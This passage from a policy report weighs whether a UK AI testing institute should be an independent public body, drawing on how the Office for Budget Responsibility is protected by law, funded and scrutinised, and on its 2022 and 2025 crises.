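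The review's principles could also support an independent AI testing body. *Non-departmental Public Bodies* (Gould, 2025), another ministerial answer, lists four: ministers should have direct policy control over decisions that affect the public; the state should avoid duplication; a wish to engage stakeholders is not enough to justify a body; and some advice should be independent. The case for an AI testing body could rest on the last principle. Ministerial control would be a weak objection, because the institute does not regulate and its findings decide nothing by themselves.

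The strongest criticism of public bodies concerns their power to make decisions that voters cannot reverse. Evans, whose article promotes a review of such bodies by the think tank Policy Exchange, cites the Financial Conduct Authority. It persisted for almost a year with diversity rules that the then business secretary opposed and that were forecast to cost companies over £300 million a year. A body that only reports its findings cannot impose such costs, although a damning report could hurt a developer. Policy Exchange's test is whether a function needs "genuine independence from ministers", and the case for independence is stronger for establishing whether a model is dangerous than for most functions.

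Critics of the government's approach think it discourages useful bodies. The Institute for Government says the last-resort rule contributed to the abolition of the Audit Commission and the outsourcing of probation. Civil Service World's *Lost in the frenzy to slash costs* argues that the current review looks like a narrow search for savings, when independent bodies often exist because their work needs specialist skills or has to continue from one government to the next. Both reasons apply to AI testing, but these critics have an interest in a well-staffed public sector, and neither reason shows that any particular new body is worth its cost.

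### Applying the tests to the institute's work

The three tests apply to functions, and the institute has several. Taking four of them separately gives different answers.

Testing AI models easily meets the technical test. It also meets the facts test, because whether a model can help someone make anthrax is a factual question, and a minister who has just signed an agreement with the developer should have no part in answering it. Impartiality matters less here because the answer has little to do with party politics. The tests would allow a non-departmental public body, but a protected unit would probably work just as well, since only the choice of model tests and the judgement about results need protecting.

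Of the body's functions, publishing findings has the strongest case for independence. Writing up a result safely takes expertise, but the main danger is that a minister delays or softens it. Publishing therefore passes the facts test. Unlike testing, it also clearly passes the impartiality test, because the timing of a finding can help or embarrass a government. A legal duty to publish, like the accident investigators', would be enough for publication alone. If the body must also correct ministers who misquote it, the nearest model is the UK Statistics Authority.

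Classified security work, by contrast, is better suited to a department. Much of the expertise it needs is already inside government, in the intelligence agencies. Ministers are the main readers of the results and have to decide how to act on them, and under the Cabinet Office's guide, arm's-length bodies may not take decisions that properly belong to ministers. Elected ministers should also direct national security operations and take the blame when they fail. That is a better argument than secrecy, which does not by itself require a department. In 2021 the government made the Atomic Weapons Establishment, which builds the UK's nuclear warheads, a non-departmental public body.

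Awarding grants does not establish facts, but it passes the technical test and arguably the impartiality test, since researchers who criticise the government should have an equal chance of funding. Approval also involves checking whether an existing body could do the job, and UK Research and Innovation, the main public funder of research, could. It is already a non-departmental public body, and ARIA also funds research. The tests would justify making this function independent, but not creating a new organisation for it.

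It would be a mistake to split the work between a protected testing unit, an independent publisher, a security team in the Cabinet Office and a grants programme elsewhere, as these answers suggest if taken literally. The staff who test whether a model can attack a corporate network are also best able to advise on a real attack, and there are too few of them to divide. A separate testing body would also need its own security-cleared staff, secure computers and agreements with the intelligence agencies, and developers would have to give sensitive access to more organisations than they do now.

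Separating publication from testing would do the most damage, because an independent publisher could release only what the testers passed on. If the testers still worked for a minister, the minister could influence them before the publisher received anything, and the public would still see a reassuring "independent" label on the results.

The cost is harder to judge. Each new body needs its own board, accounts, lawyers and personnel staff, which is a heavy burden for an organisation of the institute's size. The National Audit Office's *Reorganising central government bodies* (2012) found that departments reorganising their public bodies did not understand the one-off or continuing costs well enough. Those departments were mostly bringing work back in, but moving work out causes similar disruption. The Institute for Government's *Abolishing public bodies* (2023), which examined six closures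 over 20 years, found that badly managed ones damaged morale and disrupted services in unforeseen ways. A drop in morale could do the institute more harm than the expense or disruption, because its staff can easily find better-paid jobs.

Three of the institute's four functions belong together, but grant-making could easily be moved to another body. Assessing applications takes technical staff away from testing, a concern Cavanaugh and Camilleri had already raised. Another funder could administer the grants while the institute advised on what to fund.

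Testing and security work could stay in one organisation under different legal rules. An Act could forbid ministers to direct the tests or the findings while allowing them to direct the security work, whether the organisation stayed in the Cabinet Office or became a non-departmental public body. ARIA's Act already combines general freedom for the agency with a ministerial power to give directions on national security. That power would need tighter limits for AI testing, because nearly every important finding about a frontier model bears on national security, and a minister could use the exception to suppress almost any of them.

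If the limits held, a protected unit would be enough to stop ministers interfering with findings, with less disruption. But a department that also promotes AI would still control the institute's budget and its staff's careers. A non-departmental public body would employ the staff itself, though the department would still control its budget, and foreign governments would find its independence easier to recognise. Creating one is worth the extra disruption only if the concern is slow pressure through money and careers, and if the Act also protects the budget.

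## How the Office for Budget Responsibility is protected by law

Much like the AI Security Institute, the OBR began as a small team inside a government department, with no Act of Parliament establishing it. George Osborne set it up in May 2010, days after becoming chancellor, to remove political influence from the Treasury's forecasts. Within weeks it was clear that ministers could stay out of the forecasts and people might still not believe that they had.

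### The interim body of 2010

Osborne needed forecasts for an emergency Budget on 22 June, which left no time to recruit staff. Sir Alan Budd, once the Treasury's chief economic adviser, led the interim OBR with Geoffrey Dicks and Graham Parker. Eight Treasury employees formed their secretariat. They worked in the Treasury building and drew on forecasters in the Treasury, HM Revenue and Customs (the tax authority) and the Department for Work and Pensions, who numbered more than 100 at the busiest point. Some of the Treasury officials who helped them were also advising Osborne on what to put in the Budget.

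On 12 July the three sent Osborne their advice on a permanent body. In *Establishing the Office for Budget Responsibility*, Budd, Dicks and Parker (2010) stated "without reservation" that ministers had played no part in the forecasts, but conceded that working in the Treasury, with Treasury staff, had still raised doubts about their independence. They considered these doubts unfounded and may well have been right, but they were defending their own work and outsiders had no way to check. The institute's directors would have the same difficulty today if someone accused a minister of softening a test result.

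Budd and colleagues decided against giving the OBR a full forecasting staff of its own because it would be far too expensive. Most of the staff would have little to do between Budgets, and officials who work on a tax all year forecast it better. They proposed moving only the core forecasting posts out of the Treasury, hiring some outsiders as well, and finding an office near the Treasury but not in its building. They also wanted Parliament to have a role in appointing the OBR's leaders, and wanted a law to set out its duties and independence. They did not recommend a particular legal form, because they thought clear rules on governance and accountability could secure the OBR's independence under any of them.

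The government took most of this advice. The OBR now rents space in a building it shares with the Ministry of Justice, a short walk from the Treasury.

### Four documents of unequal strength

The Office for Budget Responsibility lists four documents that set out its rights and responsibilities. The strongest is the Budget Responsibility and National Audit Act 2011, which only Parliament can change.

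Section 1 of the Act requires the Treasury to write a Charter for Budget Responsibility, which contains the government's fiscal rules and guidance that the OBR must follow. A new version takes effect only when the House of Commons approves it, though a government with a majority can usually win that vote. Under section 6, the Treasury must publish any change to the guidance in draft at least 28 days before it puts the new charter to Parliament, which gives critics some time to object.

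The framework document, which the Treasury writes in consultation with the OBR, covers management, audit and budgeting. HM Treasury (2011) stated in the first version that it "does not convey any legal powers or responsibilities". HM Treasury (2014) mentioned a requirement to review it every three years, but the version published by HM Treasury (2019) was still in use in 2026. The fourth document is a memorandum of understanding between the OBR and the three departments it relies on most. It covers working arrangements, such as the ten weeks' notice that the OBR gets before a forecast.

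The Act protects the OBR's freedom to choose its own methods, but the promise of a budget three years ahead is only in the charter, so anyone copying the OBR needs to check where each protection is set out.

### Duties and discretion

Section 4 of the Act gives the OBR one main duty, to examine and report on the sustainability of the public finances. That duty covers its forecasts, its assessment of the government's performance against its main fiscal rule, its long-term analysis and a yearly review of the accuracy of its earlier forecasts. Section 8 requires the OBR to publish each of these reports, lay it before Parliament and send the Treasury a copy. The OBR does not need a minister's agreement to do so.

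Section 5 gives the OBR "complete discretion" in how it performs this duty, within limits that the Act sets. The OBR must also follow the Treasury's guidance, which could leave it with little discretion in practice, but section 6 forbids the charter to deal with the OBR's methods. The Treasury can therefore tell the OBR when to produce a forecast and what it must contain, but not how to arrive at the numbers. This is probably the most useful provision in the Act for an AI testing body, whose minister will have legitimate views about which risks matter but should have none about how to score a test.

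HM Treasury's *Charter for Budget Responsibility Autumn 2025* (2026) extends the OBR's discretion to its judgements, the content of its publications and its research programme. The chancellor chooses the dates of the main forecasts, and the OBR sets the timetable for its other reports.

Section 5 also requires the OBR to work objectively, transparently and impartially. These duties are hard to enforce, but section 4 makes compliance easier to check by requiring each report to explain the main assumptions and risks behind it.

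Section 5 also requires the OBR to take account of the government's policies and forbids it to consider what any alternative would do. Under the charter, it should not comment on the merits of policies either. So the OBR can estimate what the chancellor's cut in fuel duty would cost, but it cannot call the cut unwise or estimate the cost of the opposition's plan. The public therefore goes without an official costing of each party's plans, which would be useful at elections, but ministers find it harder to dismiss the OBR as a political opponent. Many attendees at a seminar Budd held in June 2010 were puzzled by such a narrow remit, because similar bodies abroad comment much more freely on government policy.

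Section 9 entitles the OBR to any government information it reasonably needs, and to explanations from whoever holds it. "Government information" means information held by ministers and departments, so the same clause would not help an AI testing body get a model from a private company. The right is also subject to other laws on disclosure, and under the charter the OBR does not ask the tax authority for information that identifies a taxpayer. The OBR can't request information it doesn't know about, so the charter requires the Treasury to volunteer what it knows about pressures on departments' budgets, before each forecast and at regular intervals in between.

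The government has stopped an OBR publication at least once. The OBR planned to release a document, not one of its full forecasts, on 7 November 2019, during the election campaign. Mark Sedwill, then cabinet secretary (the most senior civil servant), told it not to, citing the government's election guidance for civil servants and public bodies. The think tank Prime Economics (2019) argued that the Act and the charter appeared to let the OBR choose the date. But the OBR's staff are civil servants under the same Act, so general civil service rules applied to them. An AI testing body with the same status might have to withhold an urgent finding for weeks unless its Act allowed it to publish during election campaigns.

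### Appointments and dismissals

Schedule 1 to the Act contains the rules on who runs the OBR. The OBR's chair and two other members form the Budget Responsibility Committee, which is responsible for the forecasts and cannot delegate them. The chancellor appoints all three, but only with the consent of the MPs on the Treasury Committee. Each must have relevant knowledge or experience and can serve at most two five-year terms.

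The chancellor can dismiss them only on listed grounds, such as misconduct, bankruptcy or failing to comply with their terms of appointment, and again only if the Treasury Committee consents. The list alone would be weak protection, because the chancellor also sets some of the terms of appointment. Osborne gave MPs this veto to put the OBR's independence beyond doubt, according to the Treasury Committee's *The Office for Budget Responsibility* (2026).

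The Treasury Committee can veto a nominee for chair, but it cannot make the chancellor nominate one. Richard Hughes resigned as chair on 1 December 2025, after outsiders got early access to that November's forecast, and the Treasury took more than six months to propose a successor. The committee approved Jonathan Haskel, an economist, in July 2026. The delay looks like slow recruitment rather than a deliberate tactic, since the Treasury did not open applications until 20 February and held interviews in May. The two remaining members ran the OBR in the meantime and produced a forecast in March. But the Act sets no deadline for a nomination, so a chancellor who disliked the OBR could leave its chair empty. The committee responded to the delay by warning that a future committee could ignore any Treasury request to act quickly, but that would only leave the post empty for longer.

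Under the Act, if the Treasury Committee changes its name or loses its functions, the Speaker of the House of Commons decides any question about which committee takes over its veto. An Act on AI testing would need a similar rule, because the department responsible for the institute ceased to exist in July 2026.

The other rule is in the second half of the Act, which concerns the National Audit Office. It bars the office's former head for two years from working for any organisation whose accounts the head could audit. The Act places no such restriction on the OBR's members, who do not examine private companies. The head of an AI testing body would examine such companies and could expect job offers from them.

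### Money

The Act's protection of the OBR is weakest on funding. Schedule 1 lets the Treasury pay the OBR whatever it "considers appropriate", at the times and on the conditions it chooses. Section 23 protects the National Audit Office's budget much better. The NAO estimates its own funding needs, a commission of MPs reviews the estimate and puts it to the House of Commons, and the Treasury can only offer advice. Parliament passed both arrangements in the same Act, so it evidently chose not to give the OBR's budget similar protection.

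The charter makes up for some of this. In it, the Treasury promises a budget that always extends at least three years ahead, and lets the OBR decide how to divide it. The OBR has £6.372 million a year until March 2028, according to the Office for Budget Responsibility's *Annual report and accounts 2025-26* (2026), and it spent £5.99 million of that in the first year. The sum does not rise with inflation. When the OBR published those accounts in June 2026, the settlement had less than two years left, so the Treasury was not obviously keeping its promise. The OBR's non-executive members were still pleased with the deal and said it had made the organisation more secure.

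The OBR's budget of £6 million is also so small that few chancellors would be tempted to cut it. The institute's budget is many times larger, so a promise that has been enough to protect the OBR's funding might not protect the institute's in a difficult spending round.

### Checks on the OBR itself

The Act also requires the OBR to have at least two non-executive members, whom it nominates and the chancellor appoints. They cannot alter a forecast, but they keep the OBR's work under review and publish a judgement each year on whether it has been objective, transparent and impartial.

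The OBR picks its own overseers, which is not ideal, but letting the chancellor pick them freely would be worse. Outside review is a partial remedy. At least once every five years, the non-executive members must appoint a qualified outsider to examine the OBR's reports, and the OBR must publish the result. Laura van Geest, who used to run the Dutch government's forecasting bureau, carried out the third review in 2025 and made 11 recommendations. One led to the rolling three-year budget, a change the OBR could not have made by itself.

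The yearly comparison of forecasts with results is a more frequent check. In July 2025 the OBR reported that its forecasts for 2023-24 had overestimated growth, underestimated inflation and significantly underestimated government borrowing. It makes sense to require this comparison by law, since most organisations would prefer not to publish their mistakes.

### What ministers keep

Ministers still decide what counts as responsible budgeting. The main fiscal rule in the present charter is that the current budget, which leaves out investment, must be in surplus in 2029-30. A second rule requires debt to be falling as a share of the economy by the same year. The chancellor can propose different rules to the Commons at any time, and can suspend the existing ones in an emergency after asking the OBR how serious the emergency is and justifying the suspension to Parliament. The OBR only reports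 whether the government is likely to meet its own rules.

Ministers also nominate the OBR's members, fund it and write its charter. With a majority in Parliament they can change its duties too, as they did in 2026. The Budget Responsibility and National Audit Act 2011 originally required the OBR to assess the government against its main fiscal rule twice a year, and the Finance Act 2026 reduced this to once. HM Treasury's *Draft Charter for Budget Responsibility Autumn 2025* (2026) presented the change as a way to make policy more certain, in response to recommendations from the International Monetary Fund. In the Commons debate on 24 February, recorded in Parallel Parliament's *Charter for Budget Responsibility* (2026), an opposition MP called it the most significant change in the new charter and complained that the government had made it "at a stroke".

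The change does less harm than that suggests, because the OBR still publishes two full forecasts a year and anyone can compare the figures with the rules. To make the change, the government needed a clause in a Finance Act and a new charter, which it had to publish in draft and defend in the Commons. By contrast, Peter Kyle dropped bias from the AI institute's work in 2025 with a speech and a letter.

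### Reliance on departments

The OBR still depends heavily on the departments whose figures it judges. Its *Economic and fiscal outlook* (2026) describes how the forecast for the October 2026 Budget was made. Over the summer the OBR prepared its own forecast of the economy, including prices, earnings and unemployment. It gave these figures to the relevant departments, which used them to forecast each tax and type of spending. OBR staff then questioned the officials about recent data and their methods. On 25 September the Treasury sent the OBR its planned Budget measures, and the OBR estimated their effects. The three members of the Budget Responsibility Committee take full responsibility for the result, but officials who work for ministers did much of the calculation.

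Catherine Walsh of Cardiff University thinks this makes the OBR much less independent than most people believe. In *How independent is the OBR, and why does it matter?* (2021), she points out that the Treasury writes the charter, funds the OBR and supplied most of its first staff, and that new recruits still mostly come from the departments it works with. The OBR inherited its model of the economy from the Treasury, and the two still maintain it together. Under the memorandum in force when she wrote, the Treasury also chaired the joint groups on the costs of policy and welfare measures. In her view, the OBR independently answers only a narrow set of questions about the Treasury, which the Treasury has chosen and helps to answer.

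The OBR's ties to the Treasury have become closer in some ways since then. The OBR moved its computers to the Treasury's network in December 2023, although it keeps its files separate. It also buys payroll, procurement and personnel services from the Treasury to save money. In March 2026 the Treasury published the OBR's main forecast on its behalf, on the government's website instead of the OBR's own.

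Reviewers from the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, had already answered much of this criticism, and Walsh summarises their defence fairly. They found that the OBR's leaders control their own staff and have built a culture of independence, and that outsiders can inspect the OBR's methods and sources. They also found that strict procedures govern what officials from other departments contribute, and that everyone understands where the OBR's role stops. Walsh replies that the same reviewers thought the Treasury would trust the OBR less if it were more independent, which implies that its independence has limits.

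The OBR also scrutinises what departments send it. In preparing the October 2026 forecast, it asked for more information on many of the draft costings, or for changes to them (Office for Budget Responsibility, 2026). Under the charter, it must state whether it agrees with each of the government's costings, disagrees, or has had too little time or information to judge. The two members running it in June 2026 reported that nobody in government had pressed them to change their analysis or conclusions. This is their own account, but they gave it in a public document that officials or former colleagues could have contradicted.

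Walsh is more convincing about the questions the OBR considers than about the conclusions it reaches. The choice of questions matters. *Safety in numbers*, Future Governance Forum's critique of the OBR and other economic institutions, gives the example of Osborne's cuts to Sure Start, a network of centres for young children. The OBR counted the cuts as a saving and did not estimate the long-term costs of children's worse health and education. But Walsh gives no example of the Treasury pushing the OBR to a conclusion it did not hold, and the Act would allow the OBR to refuse.

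Some of this dependence comes from Osborne's decision in 2010 to have the OBR produce the government's official forecasts. To do this, the OBR has to know what will be in the Budget before the public does, so it has to work closely with the people writing it. According to the Treasury Committee, only two of the many similar bodies around the world, the Belgian and Dutch ones, do the same. Most of the others publish a rival forecast or comment on the official one, so they can keep more distance from the government.

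An AI testing body would need less help from its department than the OBR does, because the institute's staff already run their own tests. It would instead depend on AI companies for access to the models and information about how they were built. Walsh's questions about who supplies the material and who sets the terms would apply to those companies.

### The Budget Responsibility Act 2024

Originally, the OBR had to wait for the chancellor to request a forecast. Kwasi Kwarteng did not request one for his September 2022 mini-budget, and the law did not require him to. The Budget Responsibility Act 2024 added a "fiscal lock" as section 4A of the 2011 Act.

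Under the lock, the Treasury must ask the OBR for a forecast that takes account of any "fiscally significant" measure before a minister announces it to the House of Commons. If the Treasury fails to ask and the OBR considers the measure significant, the OBR must, without needing anyone's permission, tell the Treasury Committee as soon as it reasonably can and prepare a report with its own estimate of the cost.

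The charter sets the threshold at 1% of GDP, the total value of what the economy produces in a year. A measure reaches it if it costs or saves at least that much in any one year of the forecast. In 2024 the threshold was about £30 billion, according to Norton Rose Fulbright's *Budget Responsibility Bill introduced into Parliament* (2024).

Suppose that GDP is £3,000 billion, so the threshold is £30 billion, and a chancellor announces two permanent tax cuts without asking for a forecast. By 2029-30, a cut in income tax would cost £20 billion a year and a cut in VAT £14 billion. Neither reaches the threshold alone, but the OBR must add together all the measures that were not in its last forecast. The total is £34 billion, so the lock would apply. The timing of the announcements makes no difference, so it would still apply if the second cut were announced a month later. Announcing £10 billion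 of welfare savings on the same day would reduce the net cost to £24 billion but would not prevent the lock, because the charter counts costs and savings separately. The lock would also have applied to Kwarteng's £45 billion of tax cuts.

The chancellor could avoid a report if the two cuts were a response to an emergency and were meant to end within two years. The Treasury would have to explain why the situation was an emergency, and the OBR could prepare a report anyway if it reasonably disagreed.

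The lock has some weaknesses. Section 4A requires the Treasury to request the forecast before the announcement but does not explicitly make the chancellor wait for it, although in its explanatory notes the government envisaged publishing the two together. The threshold is in the charter, so the Treasury could raise it with the approval of the Commons. The OBR also cannot block a measure or fine anyone for ignoring the rules. A determined chancellor could still announce the tax cuts, but would know that the OBR was about to publish their cost.

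## Whether independence has made the Office for Budget Responsibility credible

The OBR's legal protections are worth copying only if they have made people more willing to believe its forecasts. Belief is hard to measure, and the nearest substitutes are the accuracy of the forecasts and the interest rates that lenders charge governments with a body like the OBR. Both are open to considerable dispute. The OBR's two crises, in 2022 and 2025, are in some ways more informative.

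### Forecasts before and after 2010

Independence should remove any consistent bias towards the forecasts the chancellor wants, but an independent forecaster can still fail to foresee a pandemic. The OBR is therefore better judged on bias than on accuracy.

The most thorough comparison is the OBR's own 2023 working paper, which checked its 27 forecasts over 13 years against what had happened. According to the OBR's *Forecast evaluation report* (2023), the paper also covered the records of outside forecasters, the Bank of England, official forecasters elsewhere in Europe, and the Treasury in the 20 years before the OBR existed. The OBR had usually forecast growth and borrowing more accurately than the Treasury, and about as accurately as outside forecasters, according to a government answer to Parliament reproduced in Parallel Parliament's *Question to the HM Treasury*. An OBR witness told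 MPs, in evidence published by UK Parliament, that its forecasts had also been less biased than the Treasury's, excluding the pandemic.

The OBR was judging itself here, but others can repeat the exercise because it publishes its database of past forecasts. The difference in shocks between the two periods is a bigger problem. A comparison that leaves out the pandemic to be fair to the OBR should make a similar allowance to the Treasury for the 2008 financial crisis. Even then, the improvement might not be due to independence, since forecasters' data and methods have also changed.

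Some bias remains in the OBR's growth forecasts. According to MNI's *Net short setting most prominent on Wednesday*, a financial newswire report, they have on average been 0.4 percentage points too low one year ahead and 0.7 points too high five years ahead. Outside forecasters, who don't work for the chancellor, have made almost the same errors (0.5 points too low and 0.6 too high), so the OBR's optimism about growth is probably a failing of the profession and not a sign of political pressure. The OBR may still be able to fix it. The University of Oxford's *Why does the OBR keep making large forecasting errors* (2026) criticises the OBR for overestimating growth and productivity, and argues that it could significantly improve its model.

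Optimism about borrowing is harder to excuse. The Institute for Fiscal Studies, a research institute, looked at 40 years of official borrowing forecasts in *Chancellors' responses to economic news*. The average error was 1.8% of GDP, and borrowing tended to be towards the top of the range forecasters had predicted. This was true of the Treasury's forecasts and has remained true of the OBR's.

For example, in March 2024 the OBR expected the government to borrow £87 billion in 2024-25, but it borrowed £152 billion. Tax revenue was almost exactly as forecast, so the whole error was in the spending forecast, according to the OBR's *Forecast evaluation report* (2026). Inflation and interest rates stayed higher than expected, which raised spending on benefits and debt interest. The new government that took office in July 2024 also substantially increased departments' budgets that autumn.

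The OBR could not have allowed for that last decision, because it has to base its forecasts on the policies ministers have announced. A chancellor can no longer manipulate the forecast but can still plan implausibly tight spending for later years, and the OBR must use those plans. Independence seems to have made the forecasts somewhat less optimistic without making the plans they rely on more realistic. An AI testing body would have a similar weakness if it had to assume that a developer's promised safeguards would work.

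### Borrowing costs

Lenders charge a government more if they doubt that it will control its debts, so a credible watchdog should make borrowing cheaper. Curtice, Smith and Stone (2026) estimate the saving in *The OBR*, written for the Resolution Foundation, a think tank. They cite three studies, two of them published by the International Monetary Fund, for the finding that effective fiscal rules monitored by an independent body reduce borrowing costs by 1.2 to 1.8 percentage points on average. They multiply this by the UK government's gross debt, which their figures imply was a little over £3 trillion, to get a saving of £37 billion to £55 billion a year.

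The OBR costs about £6 million a year, so it would pay for itself about sixty times over even if it were responsible for only a hundredth of the lower figure. The estimate relies on some generous assumptions, but the case for having an OBR doesn't depend on it being right.

The calculation applies the discount to the whole debt at once, but the interest on most government bonds is fixed when the Treasury sells them. A government that lost its credibility would pay the full penalty only after replacing its old bonds, which would take many years. The calculation also assumes that the UK benefits as much as the average country. It might benefit less, since it borrows in its own currency and has a long record of repaying its debts.

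In their summary, Curtice and colleagues credit the saving to bodies like the OBR, but the underlying estimate is for effective rules and a watchdog together. The UK has had fiscal rules since 1997, so the OBR's own contribution is the effect of having an outsider, rather than the Treasury, check them. Nobody has estimated that effect separately, but it may be considerable, because under the early rules some economists suspected the Treasury of starting from the result it wanted and adjusting the forecast to fit.

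Cause and effect are also hard to separate in studies of this kind. A government that is already careful with money is more likely to want a fiscal watchdog, and lenders would have trusted it anyway. Looking only at "effective" rules makes this worse, since rules tend to be effective where governments mean to keep them. Timing can mislead too, because several euro-zone countries set up watchdogs in about 2012 and 2013, just as the European Central Bank's promise to defend the euro was lowering their borrowing costs. The bias could instead run the other way if countries in trouble create watchdogs to appease their lenders. Researchers can adjust for debt, growth and inflation, but a country's willingness to live within its means is much harder to measure.

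The OBR quite likely makes UK borrowing somewhat cheaper. The £37 billion to £55 billion range is better read as an upper estimate of the value of the whole system of rules and scrutiny than as the value of the OBR alone.

### The mini-budget of September 2022

The closest thing to an experiment came in September 2022, when a government tried to do without the OBR. Kwasi Kwarteng, who became Liz Truss's chancellor on 6 September, announced £45 billion of tax cuts on 23 September without taking up the OBR's offer of a forecast to go with them.

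The OBR already had a draft forecast, which it later released under freedom of information law. The OBR's *FOI Information on preparatory work for the mini budget* shows that the outlook was bad even before counting the cost of the tax cuts. The OBR expected inflation to peak at 13.5% in January 2023 and a year-long recession to begin in the final quarter of 2022. It expected borrowing to be £21.8 billion a year higher, on average, than it had forecast in March, and the latest market prices would have added another £9 billion a year.

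In response, the pound fell to its lowest ever level against the dollar on 26 September, and interest rates on government bonds rose so quickly that some pension funds had to sell bonds to raise cash, which pushed rates up further. The Bank of England stepped in on 28 September to buy bonds. Truss dismissed Kwarteng on 14 October, and three days later his successor, Jeremy Hunt, reversed most of the tax cuts. Truss announced her resignation on 20 October.

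The order of events suggests that investors cared more about the tax cuts than about the missing forecast. On 26 September the Treasury promised to publish an OBR forecast in November, but the bond market kept getting worse. It calmed down considerably when Hunt reversed the tax cuts in October, a month before the OBR published anything. The draft forecast was also so gloomy that it would hardly have reassured investors after the chancellor's speech. Interest rates were already rising around the world, and the pension funds' forced sales had more to do with how the funds had invested than with the OBR.

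The missing forecast could still have mattered in two ways. Kwarteng might have announced smaller tax cuts if he had known that the OBR would publish their cost beside its forecast of a recession. Investors could also draw conclusions about the government from its refusal of the forecast, particularly as Kwarteng had dismissed the Treasury's most senior civil servant two weeks earlier. The refusal probably made a bad reaction worse, but there is no sound way to say by how much. Curtice and colleagues think the episode strongly supports the research on borrowing costs. The episode supports the claim that lenders care about scrutiny, but it can't confirm the size of the effect because so much else was going wrong.

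The political effect is easier to see. Jonathan Haskel, now the OBR's chair, told MPs that the mini-budget had tested its independence "somewhat to destruction", but that the fiscal lock that followed had left the OBR in a stronger position (transcript in Treasury Committee, *Appointment of Professor Jonathan Haskel CBE*, 2026). Chancellors now associate bypassing the OBR with losing their jobs, which is probably a stronger deterrent than the lock itself.

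### The early release of November 2025

The OBR's other crisis was its own fault. Its main forecast document describes the Budget's measures and their effects, so anyone who reads it early can trade on it. On 26 November 2025 people were downloading it almost an hour before Rachel Reeves, then chancellor, began to deliver the Budget.

The OBR ran its own website using WordPress, a common publishing program. WordPress can hide a document until a set time by showing it only to people who are logged in. But staff uploaded the forecast through an add-on that gave it a separate web address, and because of a mistake in the site's settings, that address worked at once. The Stack's *OBR budget leak blamed on Wordpress* explains that the address also followed the same pattern as in previous years, so an outsider only had to change the date. According to the BBC (2025), the site received 44 unsuccessful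 requests for the address from 5:16 that morning before one succeeded at 11:35, five minutes after the upload began. The OBR needed 33 minutes to take the document down.

The OBR's non-executive members, Sarah Hogg and Susan Rice, investigated the incident with help from Ciaran Martin, a former head of the National Cyber Security Centre. In their report of 1 December, they called it the "worst failure" in the OBR's history, according to Nation.Cymru. Richard Hughes resigned as chair the same day.

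The NCSC's later analysis, *Early access to OBR Economic and Fiscal Outlook* (2026), agreed that the settings were to blame and found no sign of a hostile attack, collusion or accidental early publication. But the NCSC had more of the site's records, and it counted at least 24,701 early downloads, compared with 43 in the first investigation (PQ Magazine's *One big leak*). The same fault had exposed the March 2025 forecast. A minister had already told the Commons that someone who tried an address so persistently might have succeeded before, and that the Treasury would contact previous chancellors (Parallel Parliament's *Office for Budget Responsibility Forecasts Debate* (2025)).

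The OBR's independence contributed to this. In a Commons exchange recorded in Westminster Brief's *OBR*, an MP said that the OBR had apparently kept a separate website to ensure its full independence from the Treasury. A separate site makes it harder for a minister to delay or alter a publication, but it also made an organisation of about 50 people responsible for the security of one of the most valuable documents in government.

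Curtice and colleagues partly blame a lack of money. They point out that Belgium's official forecaster has twice the OBR's staff and the Dutch one about three times as many, though both countries have smaller economies. The minister replied in the Commons that the OBR's budget had risen by 45% since 2021-22 and that it could spend the money as it liked. He had a point, since correcting a website's settings costs very little. But a small body has few specialists who would notice wrong settings, and the OBR's economists were unlikely to notice them.

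The OBR has since given up some of its separation from government, and now publishes through both the government's main website and its own. The OBR's *Response to the November 2025 Economic and fiscal outlook publication error* (2026) describes this arrangement as interim. The trade seems reasonable, because the OBR's legal duty to publish its reports protects it better than a separate website did, provided that the Treasury never holds up a document due for release.

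The affair damaged the OBR's reputation for competence, but it gave no reason to think that ministers had influenced the forecast. Hughes's quick resignation probably helped to stop doubts about the OBR's competence from becoming doubts about its independence. An AI testing body with the same weakness might suffer more damage, because it could release working instructions for a cyber-attack, whereas the OBR let investors see a Budget early.

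### A new chair and a new government

The Treasury Committee opened an inquiry into the OBR on 12 December 2025, less than two weeks after Hughes resigned. Politicians from several parties had already been complaining about the OBR's forecasts and its power, so the inquiry was a good opportunity for anyone who wanted to weaken the OBR. The committee received 27 written submissions and held four hearings, where it questioned both critics and former chairs of the OBR.

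*Don't shoot the messenger* (2026) concluded in September that the OBR should keep its position and its independence. It argued that calls for reform often come from people who want to spend more, and that changing the forecaster is a poor substitute for a coherent economic policy. Its main recommendation was an additional ten-year forecast, so that governments could show the benefits of investments that take longer than five years to pay off. The fiscal rules would still depend on the five-year forecast. This is a sensible response to the complaint that the OBR discourages investment, though a ten-year forecast would be even less likely to be right.

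The committee had meanwhile approved Haskel as chair. At his hearing on 15 July, MPs asked whether anyone in government had approached him about the job, who had seen his written answers and whether anyone had suggested changing them. He said he had seen the advertisement like everybody else and nobody had asked him to change an answer. They also asked about his politics (he had briefly belonged to the Labour Party in Putney at about 20) and his limited experience of forecasting the public finances. Most usefully, they asked what he would do if a chancellor cut the OBR's budget or pressed it to change a forecast. He said he would first go to the Treasury about a cut, and would come to the committee in public if things became insupportable.

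These were good questions, but the committee was not in a strong position to reject him. The post had been empty for more than seven months, and Haskel had less time than usual to complete his written answers. In June John Grady, one of the committee's MPs, had worked out that the OBR would need notice by 18 August of a Budget on 28 October (Treasury Committee, 2026). The Budget did take place on that date. If the MPs had vetoed Haskel in July, the OBR would almost certainly have prepared for it without a chair, so the government's delay weakened their veto.

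Andy Burnham's new government has so far worked within the fiscal system it inherited, though it might have been expected to weaken the OBR's influence. Louise Haigh, now first secretary of state, called in a September 2025 article for Labour to break its "fiscal straitjacket". Curtice and colleagues cite the article as an example of blaming the OBR for the country's problems. But John Healey, the new chancellor, told the Treasury Committee in July that the government would abide by the fiscal rules and keep a buffer against them (Healey (2026)). In HM Treasury's *Budget 2026* (2026), the government said it was meeting its main rule by £15 billion in 2029-30 and its debt rule by £24 billion.

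The main recent change came in January 2026, when Reeves (2026) confirmed that the OBR's spring forecast would be an interim update without an assessment of the government against its main fiscal rule. This was the first result of the move from two assessments a year to one, and it gave her one fewer occasion to change policy in response to a forecast.

### Forecasts and political choice

Some critics of the OBR's power have reasons other than wanting to spend more. Formally, the OBR only reports whether the government is on course to meet its fiscal rules, but a chancellor with little room to spare has to raise taxes or cut spending whenever the forecast gets worse, and three unelected economists decide that forecast.

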